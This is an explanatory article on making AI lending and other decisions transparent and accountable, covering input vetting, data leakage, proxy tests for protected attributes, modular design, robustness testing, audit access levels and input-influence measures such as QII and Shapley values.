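# Vetting inputs, splitting systems into modules and testing robustness: three ways to make AI decisions more transparent and accountable

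## What input vetting, modular design and robustness testing each reveal

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applications, read medical scans, rank job candidates and select benefit claims for investigation. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to past cases instead of writing the decision rules themselves. The fitted model is often too large for anyone to follow its arithmetic in full, but three methods can still reveal part of how it works. An organisation can vet the inputs, which are all the data the system receives when it makes a decision. It can build the system from modules, each with a defined task and results that a person can inspect separately. Or it can test robustness by changing the conditions and recording whether the decisions stay the same.

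A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year. Its model uses 40 inputs, including monthly income, rent, debt repayments, months in the current job and postcode, to score each application from 0 to 100. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant scores 57 and asks why.

### Why the weights do not explain a refusal

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and together with the inputs they fully determine the score. A traditional scorecard has one weight per input, and the score is the sum of each input times its weight. A loan officer can therefore read through a 40-line scorecard and find the inputs that lowered the applicant's score most.

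Suppose the lender has replaced the scorecard with a small neural network that has two layers of 200 units between the 40 inputs and the score. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network has 40 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 48,200 weights, not counting a few hundred constants.

That is a lot to read, but the bigger problem is that no single weight has a fixed effect on the score. For example, a unit might compute income minus three times debt repayments, and pass on zero if the result is negative. For an applicant who earns £2,000 a month and repays £900, the result is −700, so the unit passes on zero, and £500 more income changes nothing. For an applicant who earns the same but repays £400, the unit passes on 800, and £500 more income raises that to 1,300. The weights are the same in both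 cases, but income's effect on the score depends on the other inputs, and in the full network it depends on them through 400 units at once.

Language models have billions of weights, and researchers disagree about how well their parts can be interpreted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes single units, or neurons, that respond to several unrelated concepts. It also describes the superposition hypothesis, on which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. If that is right, reading a model neuron by neuron will reveal little about how it works. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the learned features that researchers had been using instead, and they traced causal circuits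 through those neurons. Researchers can also train models to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a model's weights to zero and got circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same training loss. However, at a fixed total size, fewer non-zero weights made the model less capable.

So the arithmetic may well become easier to read. But even a perfect circuit diagram would leave part of the applicant's question unanswered, because the applicant also wants to know whether the lender had good grounds for relying on what the circuit detects.

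### Transparency and accountability

Transparency here means the degree to which a given person can find out what influences a system's decisions and how. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose workings they can't. Because transparency depends on the person, the same model can be a black box to a loan applicant, partly transparent to the lender and fully transparent to the company that built it.

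Accountability is a relation between people. *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* defines it as an obligation to report or justify one's actions, backed by possible sanctions. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, it differs from transparency in requiring a justification as well as information, and somebody has to be able to question the reasoning and challenge the result. If the lender published all 48,200 weights and the full list of inputs on its website, it would become more transparent, but no more accountable unless somebody there had to answer the applicant's complaint. The lender could also be held accountable without anyone examining the model, for example if a court ordered it to compensate the applicant because of its refusal figures.

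Calls for transparency began in the 1970s with the automated scoring of consumer credit, a field close to this lender's business, although the phrase "algorithmic transparency" dates only from 2016, when Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska applied it to digital news. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, listed the drawbacks of full disclosure: lost privacy, applicants who game the published rules, lost competitive edge, and little benefit when the model is opaque anyway. De Laat favoured full transparency only for oversight bodies. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, asked who receives an explanation and who benefits from it, and listed eight types. A developer wants to debug, a user wants to check and contest one decision (Weller's example is credit approval), an expert wants to retrace a decision after something has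 gone wrong, and a tester wants to monitor safety. In two of the eight types, the explanation goes to the user but the benefit goes to the firm, which hopes to keep the user comfortable or steer them towards a purchase. Weller's evidence that this could work is a 1978 experiment at a library copying machine. People who asked to jump the queue without giving a reason succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 93% for those who gave an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and 94% for those who gave a real one. A lender could soothe refused applicants in the same way, which is why Weller wants explanations to be faithful, hiding no important detail, but admits that nobody yet has a good test for faithfulness.

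Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, disputes the premise that some systems cannot be understood. Kroll calls this a "category error" because somebody always chose the tool, gave it a purpose and judged it good enough, and outsiders can examine that judgement even where they cannot follow the mechanism. They can do so through intensional understanding, which draws on what the system is for, how its makers built it and which alternatives they rejected, or through extensional understanding, which draws on inputs, outputs and outcomes. The news organisation ProPublica used the extensional approach to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for either kind of understanding, and that good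 audit data do not produce accountability if the authorities fail to act on them. The argument is weakest where nobody seriously judged whether the system was fit for its purpose. Kroll concedes that developers too often apply learning methods to data without deciding what the results should capture, and calls this malpractice. Calling it malpractice identifies who is to blame but does not help a rejected applicant understand the decision. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, later asked for something close to Kroll's remedy: a statement of the system's goals, a measure of how far it meets them, and the evidence.

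### What each check can answer

Input vetting examines what a decision could depend on and what it does depend on. The list of 40 inputs largely establishes what it could depend on. If marital status is not on the list, the model cannot use it directly, though other inputs may together reveal it. (An input or set of inputs that reveals a legally protected characteristic in this way is a proxy.) Finding out what the decision does depend on takes an experiment. An analyst replaces the applicant's postcode with one across town and holds the other 39 inputs fixed. The score rises from 57 to 63, enough to turn a refusal into a loan. The size of the change in score is the input's influence.

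A person still has to judge whether the postcode should have that influence. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to rely on the quality of a borrower's clothes. Nice clothes may correlate strongly with income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and a reviewer should reject the model.

Splitting a system into modules can show the step at which a decision went wrong, which influence figures cannot. Suppose the lender uses three modules. One calculates disposable income, another estimates the risk of missed payments from the applicant's repayment history, and a third combines the two results into a score. The income module puts the refused applicant's disposable income at £150 a month, but the applicant calculates £850. The module has subtracted the £700 rent twice. An analyst who measured only influence would have found that rent strongly affects the score, which seems like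 what a lender would want. A loan officer who can see the £150 figure can find the mistake in minutes.

The £150 is an intermediate output, a value that one module passes to the next and that a person can inspect. Modular design helps only to the extent that such outputs match their labels, and inspecting them doesn't confirm that they do. If the income module is a trained model, its figure may vary slightly with the applicant's neighbourhood, and the scoring module may have learned to use that variation. A loan officer would still see a plausible sum of money. Researchers call this problem concept leakage.

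Robustness testing shows which changes alter a decision and which do not. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as rounding every income to the nearest £10, then reruns the 10,000 applications and counts how many decisions flip. Other tests cover changes in the world, such as a rise in interest rates or a new group of customers unlike those in the training data (a distribution shift). The results mean little unless the lender states beforehand what it is claiming. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated behaviour under specified conditions and to stated criteria. "Our model is robust" is too vague to meet this definition. A lender could instead claim that at least 99% of decisions stay the same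 when incomes are rounded to the nearest £10. That claim fails if more than 100 of the 10,000 decisions flip.

Weller argues that transparency is often a means to another end, which is a reason to take such tests seriously even when the model stays opaque. If a self-driving car passes demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to allow it on the road without fully understanding how it works, as society does with aircraft autopilots. However, Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another. A model that is unaffected by rounding may still fail when interest rates rise. Testing every possible application is also impractical. Even if each of the 40 inputs had only two possible values, there would be about 1.1 trillion different applications, which would take this lender 110 million years to process.

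### What access each check needs

What these checks can reveal depends on how much access the person running them has. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access, three of which matter most here. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: data, code, documentation, and records of how people built and used the system. White-box access doesn't automatically include this material, so someone who has all the weights may still not know where the training data came from.

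| Check | With black-box access | With white-box access | With outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vetting | Replace one input and compare the scores | Compute how sensitive the score is to each input | Read the list of inputs, trace their origin, examine the training data |
| Modular design | Very little, unless the system displays its intermediate outputs | Run a module alone and look inside it for leakage | Read the design documents and the logs of intermediate outputs |
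| Robustness testing | Send in altered applications and count changed decisions | Search for the alteration that does most damage | Learn which cases the developers tested, and try others |

Outsiders can start robustness testing sooner than the other two checks because they can begin with queries alone. Input vetting needs black-box access to measure influence and outside-the-box access to establish what the inputs are. Checking modules is close to impossible from outside because, as Casper and colleagues point out, black-box access doesn't show which subsystems a system has. They also warn that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't guarantee that there is none, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. With white-box access, testers can search for failures using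 the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the output, instead of guessing.

In practice access follows the institution. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the typical pattern: the model's owner has white-box access, an outside regulator has black-box access, and a firm that deploys somebody else's model sits in between, with logs and settings but no weights or training data. No single party sees everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), since outsiders and users also come across behaviour that never turned up in the developer's own tests. How much access auditors should get is still in dispute, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

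Many real lenders are probably in the middle position. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK finance, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms used AI, and that third parties had supplied 39% of all the systems and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The percentages are rough, because the firms were reporting on themselves and only 105 completed the full questionnaire. They still bear on Kroll's argument, because the seller may have largely made the judgement that a system is fit for use. A lender in that position can alter applications and count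 the refusals that change, but it has to get records from its supplier to find out where the training data came from or whether a module subtracts the rent twice.

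## Checking which data a system uses and what they stand for

To vet the inputs, the lender first lists them, noting where each value comes from, when it was recorded and how often it is wrong. A reviewer then decides whether the lender may lawfully use each input, whether it has a plausible connection to repayment, and whether its value is available when an application arrives. The reviewer next examines the target label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Last, the reviewer tests whether the remaining inputs reveal a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. This order saves work, because the reviewer doesn't have to run that test on inputs already rejected.

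A few lines of the lender's inventory might look like this:

| Input | Source | Date of the stored value | Error rate | Known at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Application form | Day of application | 6% | Yes |
| Debt repayments | Credit bureau | Up to 45 days earlier | 3% | Yes |
| Postcode | Application form | Day of application | Under 1% | Yes |
| Loan term | Loan ledger | Last change to the account | Unknown | Not as stored |
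| Calls from the arrears team | Collections system | After the loan starts | Unknown | No |

The error rates come from checking samples. Suppose a clerk compares 200 stated incomes with payslips and finds that 12 are off by more than a tenth. That gives 6%, although with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. A 6% average could also hide a rate of 3% among employees and 20% among the self-employed, in which case the model has much worse information about the self-employed.

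### Lawfulness and relevance

The best evidence on how lenders review inputs comes from the United States. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that produces unequal outcomes without a business necessity to justify them. Lenders review inputs mainly to guard against disparate treatment. Reviewers first look through the inputs for protected characteristics and for anything that isn't "intuitively related to credit worthiness". They then calculate which remaining inputs correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. Many institutions keep colour-coded lists of inputs. They ban red inputs, analyse yellow ones further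 and accept green ones as having a defensible link to credit.

Regulators have not set a numeric threshold for yellow, so each firm sets its own. The law can also change. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although courts have consistently held that the Act itself prohibits it. An inventory should therefore record the date of each input's last legal review.

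### Data leakage

An input may be lawful and relevant but unavailable when the decision is due. Developers train models on old cases whose outcomes they know, and the files often contain information that nobody had at the time of the decision. Training on such information is one form of data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. One study they cite predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Leakage usually makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. Every paper they reviewed that claimed complex models predict civil wars better than a decades-old statistical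 method turned out to depend on leakage.

Lending data have the same problem. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) prepared 19 public datasets on credit default for *PaMIR*, a benchmark from the fintech company zypl.ai. They checked whether each column's value could have been known when the application was scored. In the loan data from Bondora, a peer-to-peer lender, 31 columns failed this check.

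They measured the damage with the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The 46 legitimate inputs gave an AUC of 0.768. An earlier automatic rule, which dropped any column with an AUC above 0.95 on its own, would have removed only one of the 31 bad columns, leaving 30 that together predicted default perfectly. A reviewer who relied on that rule would have approved a model that tested perfectly but used columns with no useful information about a new applicant.

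A field can leak the outcome a system is meant to predict even if its name suggests something known in advance. In a file of US small-business loans, borrowers whose recorded loan term was a multiple of 12 months defaulted 3.6% of the time, and the rest defaulted 87.7% of the time. Loans that ran their full course had terms in whole years. A lender knows the term when it grants a loan, but somebody presumably overwrote the field when a loan ended early. The inventory therefore needs the date of the stored value as well as the date on which the lender first learned the term.

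Liashkov and colleagues now run eight automatic checks for leaks. They test each check by recreating the leak it was written for and confirming that the check catches it, and any lender could do the same. Automation matters more as the number of inputs grows, since two people can go through 40 inputs in an afternoon but not 4,000. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning, points out that having more inputs makes it harder to examine each one and more likely that one is illegitimate.

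A reviewer can also check for leakage after a system is in use. Hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, and such a model could score well simply by using the fact that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a check at four US health systems that counted only the predictions made before clinicians had acted. This lowered the AUC range from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Little of the model's accuracy therefore depended on clinicians' actions, although at one site its typical warning came only 1.4 hours before they acted.

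### The target label

A model can pass all these checks and still predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with patient outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year.

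The algorithm was fair when judged by how well it predicted costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. However, hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, which admitted the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

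With cost as the label, 17.7% of the patients above the cut-off were Black. The researchers then simulated a selection without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

People often misread the second figure. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained model produced it. When Obermeyer and colleagues did train new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions, nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those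 it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model picked. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but their review did not fix the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that used the scores alone.

In the hospital case, the label measured something other than what the programme was for. A label can also accurately record people's prejudice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admissions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had done. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which nobody is prejudiced. An employer defines a good employee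 as one who is rarely late, and people who can only afford to live far from work score badly even if they do the job better.

The lender should therefore prefer a label such as "missed three payments within two years" to "account sent to collections", because staff decide which accounts to send. But both labels exist only for people who got a loan. The lender will never learn whether the applicant who scored 57 would have repaid, so its accuracy figures describe accepted borrowers and may not hold for everyone who applies. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that an audit record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what each stand-in is meant to represent. The lender can add this to the inventory in one line.

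### Why deleting protected attributes fails

The hospital algorithm did not use race as an input, but removing a protected attribute leaves its proxies in the data. For example, a first name suggests sex, and a postcode may suggest ethnicity.

Removing a sensitive input such as race can also harm the group the removal is supposed to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of an algorithm that predicts disease risk partly from family history, which was less complete in Black participants' records. The version without race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the top half of risk, compared with 74.4% for the version that included race.

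An organisation also can't look for proxies if it doesn't know who belongs to which group. According to *Black Loans Matter* (2020), US banks generally may not collect protected attributes, though mortgage applicants can volunteer some. Banks therefore estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Many withhold even these estimates from the people who build the models. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers weren't allowed to see a bad test result either. They were only told that they had to change the model, and had to guess how.

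There is also no agreed definition of a proxy. Almost everything in a credit file correlates with ethnicity to some degree, because income and wealth do. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) discusses a narrower definition, under which an input is illegitimate if it still correlates with race or ethnicity after accounting for underlying credit risk. That seems closer to what people object to, but it requires a trustworthy measure of credit risk, and the target label may not be one. The two tests below define a proxy more simply, by how well someone could infer the attribute from the input. A positive result is a reason to review the input but doesn't by itself rule it out. US lenders, for example, use credit scores even though these clearly differ between demographic groups.

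### Testing all the inputs together

One test measures how much the whole list of inputs reveals about the protected attribute. An analyst trains a second model on the same 40 inputs to predict that attribute instead of repayment, then calculates the AUC on applicants left out of the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, call the result the sAUC ("s" for "sensitive"). A value near 0.5 means the inputs reveal almost nothing about group membership, and a value near 1 means they reveal so much that deleting the attribute had almost no effect.

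They measured 0.93 for sex in Adult, a dataset of US census records that researchers use to predict income, and 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, which comes from newer census data. The figure for sex in a set of chest X-rays was above 0.99, even though X-rays have no sex column to delete.

The sAUC detects combinations of inputs that look harmless separately. But Ceccon and colleagues don't say what value is too high, and because the sAUC averages over all applicants, it can miss a small group whose membership of a minority is revealed by one input. Suppose 300 of the lender's 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 40 of them are among the 100 applicants from one postcode. Knowing whether someone lives there gives an AUC of only 0.56, because the other 260 minority applicants live elsewhere. But the postcode is quite revealing for those 40 people, since 40% of its applicants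 belong to the minority, compared with 3% of all applicants.

### Testing one input for local pockets

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test based on an input's most revealing value. The analyst divides the input's values into regions, such as individual postcodes or ten equal slices of the income range, and calculates the share of applicants in each region who belong to the protected group. If the highest share reaches a threshold T, the input counts as a proxy.

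The threshold depends on how common the group is:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the minimum factor by which a region must multiply the odds of membership to count. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, under which the odds of membership inside a region equal the overall odds times the strength of the evidence the region provides.

For the lender, π is 0.03, so the overall odds are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. In the postcode the share is 40%, so the odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667, which is about 21.6 times the overall odds. Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration, which gives a threshold of 0.57/1.54, or about 37%. The postcode's share is above this threshold, so the test flags the postcode.

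A fixed threshold would treat groups very differently. If an input counted as a proxy only when some region was 95% one group, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half of the applicants, by about 614 for a group of 3%, and by less than 5 for a group of 80%. Small minorities would get almost no protection. Sharma's formula requires the same strength of evidence for every group, but the firm still has to choose B. It could calculate the factor for inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and use the results as reference points.

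The lender's result is uncertain because it is based on only 100 people. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a credible interval, since the highest share among many small regions will often be high by chance. With 40 members out of 100 applicants, the lower end is about 32%, below the 37% threshold. If the share stayed at 40%, the lender would need roughly 700 applicants from that postcode for the lower end to pass the threshold. Until then, the postcode belongs on the yellow list.

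This is harder when ethnicity is estimated. Imperfect estimates pull the share in a revealing region towards the average, so the analyst has to lower the threshold. If the lender estimated ethnicity partly from where people live, it cannot use those estimates to test the postcode, because their errors would depend on the postcode. It would need applicants to state their ethnicity.

To compare this test with the usual measures, Sharma created 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the group, and planted proxies of three shapes. The smooth proxy made membership steadily more likely as the input rose. In the pocket, the group clustered in one-tenth of the range, near the middle. The rare value occurred in only 1% of records, most of them group members. All three proxies in this table multiply the odds of membership by 40 in their most revealing region:

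| Planted proxy | Highest group share found | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Pocket | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

At B = 19 the threshold was 0.826, so the local test caught all three. Correlation missed the pocket almost entirely because it measures the difference in average value between group members and everyone else, and those averages were nearly the same with the pocket in the middle of the range. But the local test would usually have missed proxies planted exactly at the threshold, since its estimates for them averaged between 0.74 and 0.81.

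Sharma found the same weakness of averages in real records from the Adult dataset. By mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, the country of birth that revealed most about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander was the United States, where 1% of people were. The local test instead flagged countries such as the Philippines, where 95% were.

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test's arithmetic is easy to check, so Upstart's involvement is less of a concern there than for Sharma's proposed remedy, which would let lenders keep inputs they might otherwise have to drop.

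### When proxies do the most harm

A proxy does little damage unless something leads the model to treat the groups differently. Ceccon and colleagues tested when this happens, using five tables of data and two sets of medical images. They introduced controlled biases into the training data and left the test data unchanged. To simulate underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. To simulate label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable labels, such as "good credit risk", to unfavourable ones. They trained each model ten times.

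Their main measure was a gap between groups. Among people who truly had the favourable outcome, they calculated what share of each group the model recognised, then subtracted the disadvantaged group's share from the other group's. These are the results for six of their eight combinations of dataset and attribute:

| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | Gap with original data | 80% of group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
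|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing four-fifths of the group barely changed the gap. Removing the whole group clearly worsened it in only two cases, X-rays and sex in the Adult dataset. In Adult, flipping a fifth of the favourable labels did as much damage as leaving all women out of the training data.

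Flipped labels did the most harm where the inputs revealed which group a person belonged to. If a model can infer from the other inputs who is a woman, it can learn that women get the unfavourable label and give them lower scores. If it can't, the false labels lower its scores for both groups, and the gap between them grows less. To test this explanation, Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing inputs one at a time. Each removal weakened the effect of the flipped labels on the gap.

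They also suggest that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight combinations, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend saving scarce data about minorities for testing. Their "unbiased" test sets are unaltered samples of the original data, which may itself contain label bias. In practice, the lender's problem is worse because it trains and tests on labels from the same loan records, so its test results will look fine even if those labels are biased.

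The lender should therefore fix the target label first. A revealing postcode is less risky with a sound label than with one that depends on whom the collections staff chose to pursue.

### Removing a proxy or adjusting it

Removing an input is simple, and anyone with the inventory can confirm that the lender did it. Whether it reduces unfairness depends on the data. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the single input most correlated with marital status from the Adult dataset, unfairness fell sharply. In the Folktables dataset, where the proxies were weak, removing the input most correlated with ethnicity changed almost nothing.

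Removing an input may also make a model less accurate. In one of Sharma's experiments, a model used census data to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. Education was a weak proxy for one racial group, and removing it lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. People disagree about how much a loss of 0.009 matters. Black and colleagues heard of modellers who would not accept any loss, although one interviewee complained that the same firms let their models deteriorate by several percent before retraining them.

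Sharma proposes adjusting the input instead. A small additional model uses an applicant's other inputs to calculate a correction, which is added to the input that reveals group membership. During training, this model is penalised for leaving any region with a high share of group members and for making large changes. It uses the protected attribute only in training, so the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's ethnicity to score them. In the artificial data, every proxy passed the local test after adjustment, and where the proxy was a strong predictor, adjustment kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removal would have lost. For education, most settings kept between half and nine-tenths. Adding random noise also hid group membership, but it destroyed the input's predictive value.

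However, the adjustment makes only one input less revealing. The other 39 together may still reveal the group, and the sAUC could stay as high as before. The legal position is also unsettled. Many US lenders believe they may not use demographic data at any stage of building a model, and Sharma doesn't claim that an adjusted input complies with the law. The adjustment also makes decisions less transparent. A loan officer can explain a refusal that depended on rent much more easily than one that depended on "postcode, plus a correction calculated from your other answers".

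For the postcode, removal looks like the better choice. The lender should retrain the model without it, measure the loss on its own data, and consider an adjustment only if the loss is large and someone can explain to applicants what the adjusted number means. Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed about reducing disparities reported a similar practice of dropping one input at a time and retraining. A few instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Whichever method it uses, the lender should rerun both proxy tests afterwards. Neither test measures how heavily the model relies on an input, so that influence has to be measured separately.

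### Free text and retrieved documents

Suppose the lender adds a box where applicants can describe their circumstances, and a language model that reads the text along with any documents it retrieves about the applicant. Because each application now brings different inputs, the inventory has to list their sources instead: the text box, the case notes, the emails and the policy manual. For each source, the lender records who can write to it, how often it changes and how many factual errors turn up in a sample of passages. The lender also has to save the exact text the model received for each decision, since the documents may have changed by the time somebody complains.

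Each check then has to be done differently. To check lawfulness, a reviewer can't just read a list of columns, because an applicant may mention a pregnancy or a religion that the lender would never have asked about on a form. Checking for leakage depends on the date of each document. If the lender tests the system on old applications, it has to block every note that staff wrote after the original decision, or the model may read about the default it is supposed to predict.

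Proxies are the hardest part, because the way people write can reveal which group they belong to. Sharma cites experiments in which language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone, so deleting names and explicit references to ethnicity would not be enough. Sharma suggests using a classifier to estimate how strongly each incoming text reveals that the writer belongs to a protected group, then rewriting the texts that reveal too much. This is so far only a proposal, and researchers have not thoroughly tested whether rewriting a text in standard English preserves its meaning. For example, it could slightly change the meaning of an applicant's explanation, written in dialect, for a missed payment.

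## Measuring how much each input moves a decision

The lender's inventory lists 40 inputs, but training may have left some with so little weight that no realistic value would change a decision.

Neither past decisions nor the proxy tests can show which inputs a model uses. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, give the example of a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's sex and a measure of how much they can lift. Men can lift more on average, so sex will correlate with hiring even if the software uses only the lifting score. Which input the software uses matters in law, because the company might defend selecting for strength as a business necessity.

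To test this on real data, they trained a model to predict income from the Adult census records, once with sex as an input and once without. The correlation between sex and the model's predictions was 0.218 with the input and 0.215 without it. An auditor who saw only these correlations could not tell which model used sex directly. Their measure of influence was 0.036 for the first model and zero for the second.

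### Replacing one input with random draws

That measure is Quantitative Input Influence, or QII. The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a given applicant gets a loan. The analyst then replaces one input with a value drawn at random from the population of applicants, leaves the other inputs alone, reruns the model, and repeats this many times. The influence of an input is the difference it makes to the quantity of interest, Q:

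influence = Q(original data) − Q(data with the input replaced)

Suppose that, for the applicant who scored 57 and needed 60, the analyst draws 1,000 postcodes from other applications, and 380 of them raise the score to at least 60. The probability of a loan rises from 0 to 0.38, so the postcode's influence is −0.38. The minus sign means that the applicant's real postcode counts against them. An analyst who only wants to know how often the decision changes, in either direction, would report 38%.

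Drawing postcodes at random breaks the link between postcode and everything it usually correlates with, such as income. Suppose the moving company's software hires 20% of women. If it uses only the lifting score, replacing the women's recorded sex with random draws leaves that figure at 20%, while replacing their lifting scores raises it.

The number of draws needed depends on the precision the analyst wants, not on the number of applicants. By the formula Datta and colleagues use, about 740 draws give a 95% chance of being within five percentage points of the true figure, and about 18,400 give the same chance of being within one point.

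The quantity of interest can also be a gap between groups. In the Adult data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men's and women's predicted incomes, so an auditor who looked only at sex would have missed the more influential input. Datta and colleagues also tested whether their measure responds to discrimination. They assigned people random postcodes, then made a growing share of those postcodes discriminatory, so that every woman living there got the unfavourable result. The measured influence of sex rose almost in proportion to that share.

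### Sets of inputs and the Shapley value

Replacing one input at a time often shows no effect. For more than half of the 19,537 people Datta and colleagues examined in the Adult data, no single input influenced the result, even though the inputs together determined it.

Suppose, for example, that the lender approves anyone with high income or high savings. Half of applicants have high income and, independently, half have high savings. One applicant has both. If the analyst replaces only one of these inputs, the other still secures the loan, so each has zero influence on this applicant's decision. But if the analyst replaces both, the new values are both low a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and the lender then refuses the loan.

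The Shapley value divides this 25% between the two inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide what a group of players earns together. The analyst puts the inputs in some order, replaces them one after another, and credits each input with the change its replacement adds. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If the analyst replaces income first, nothing changes, and replacing savings then adds the whole 25%. If the analyst replaces savings first, income gets the 25%. Each input's average is therefore 12.5%.

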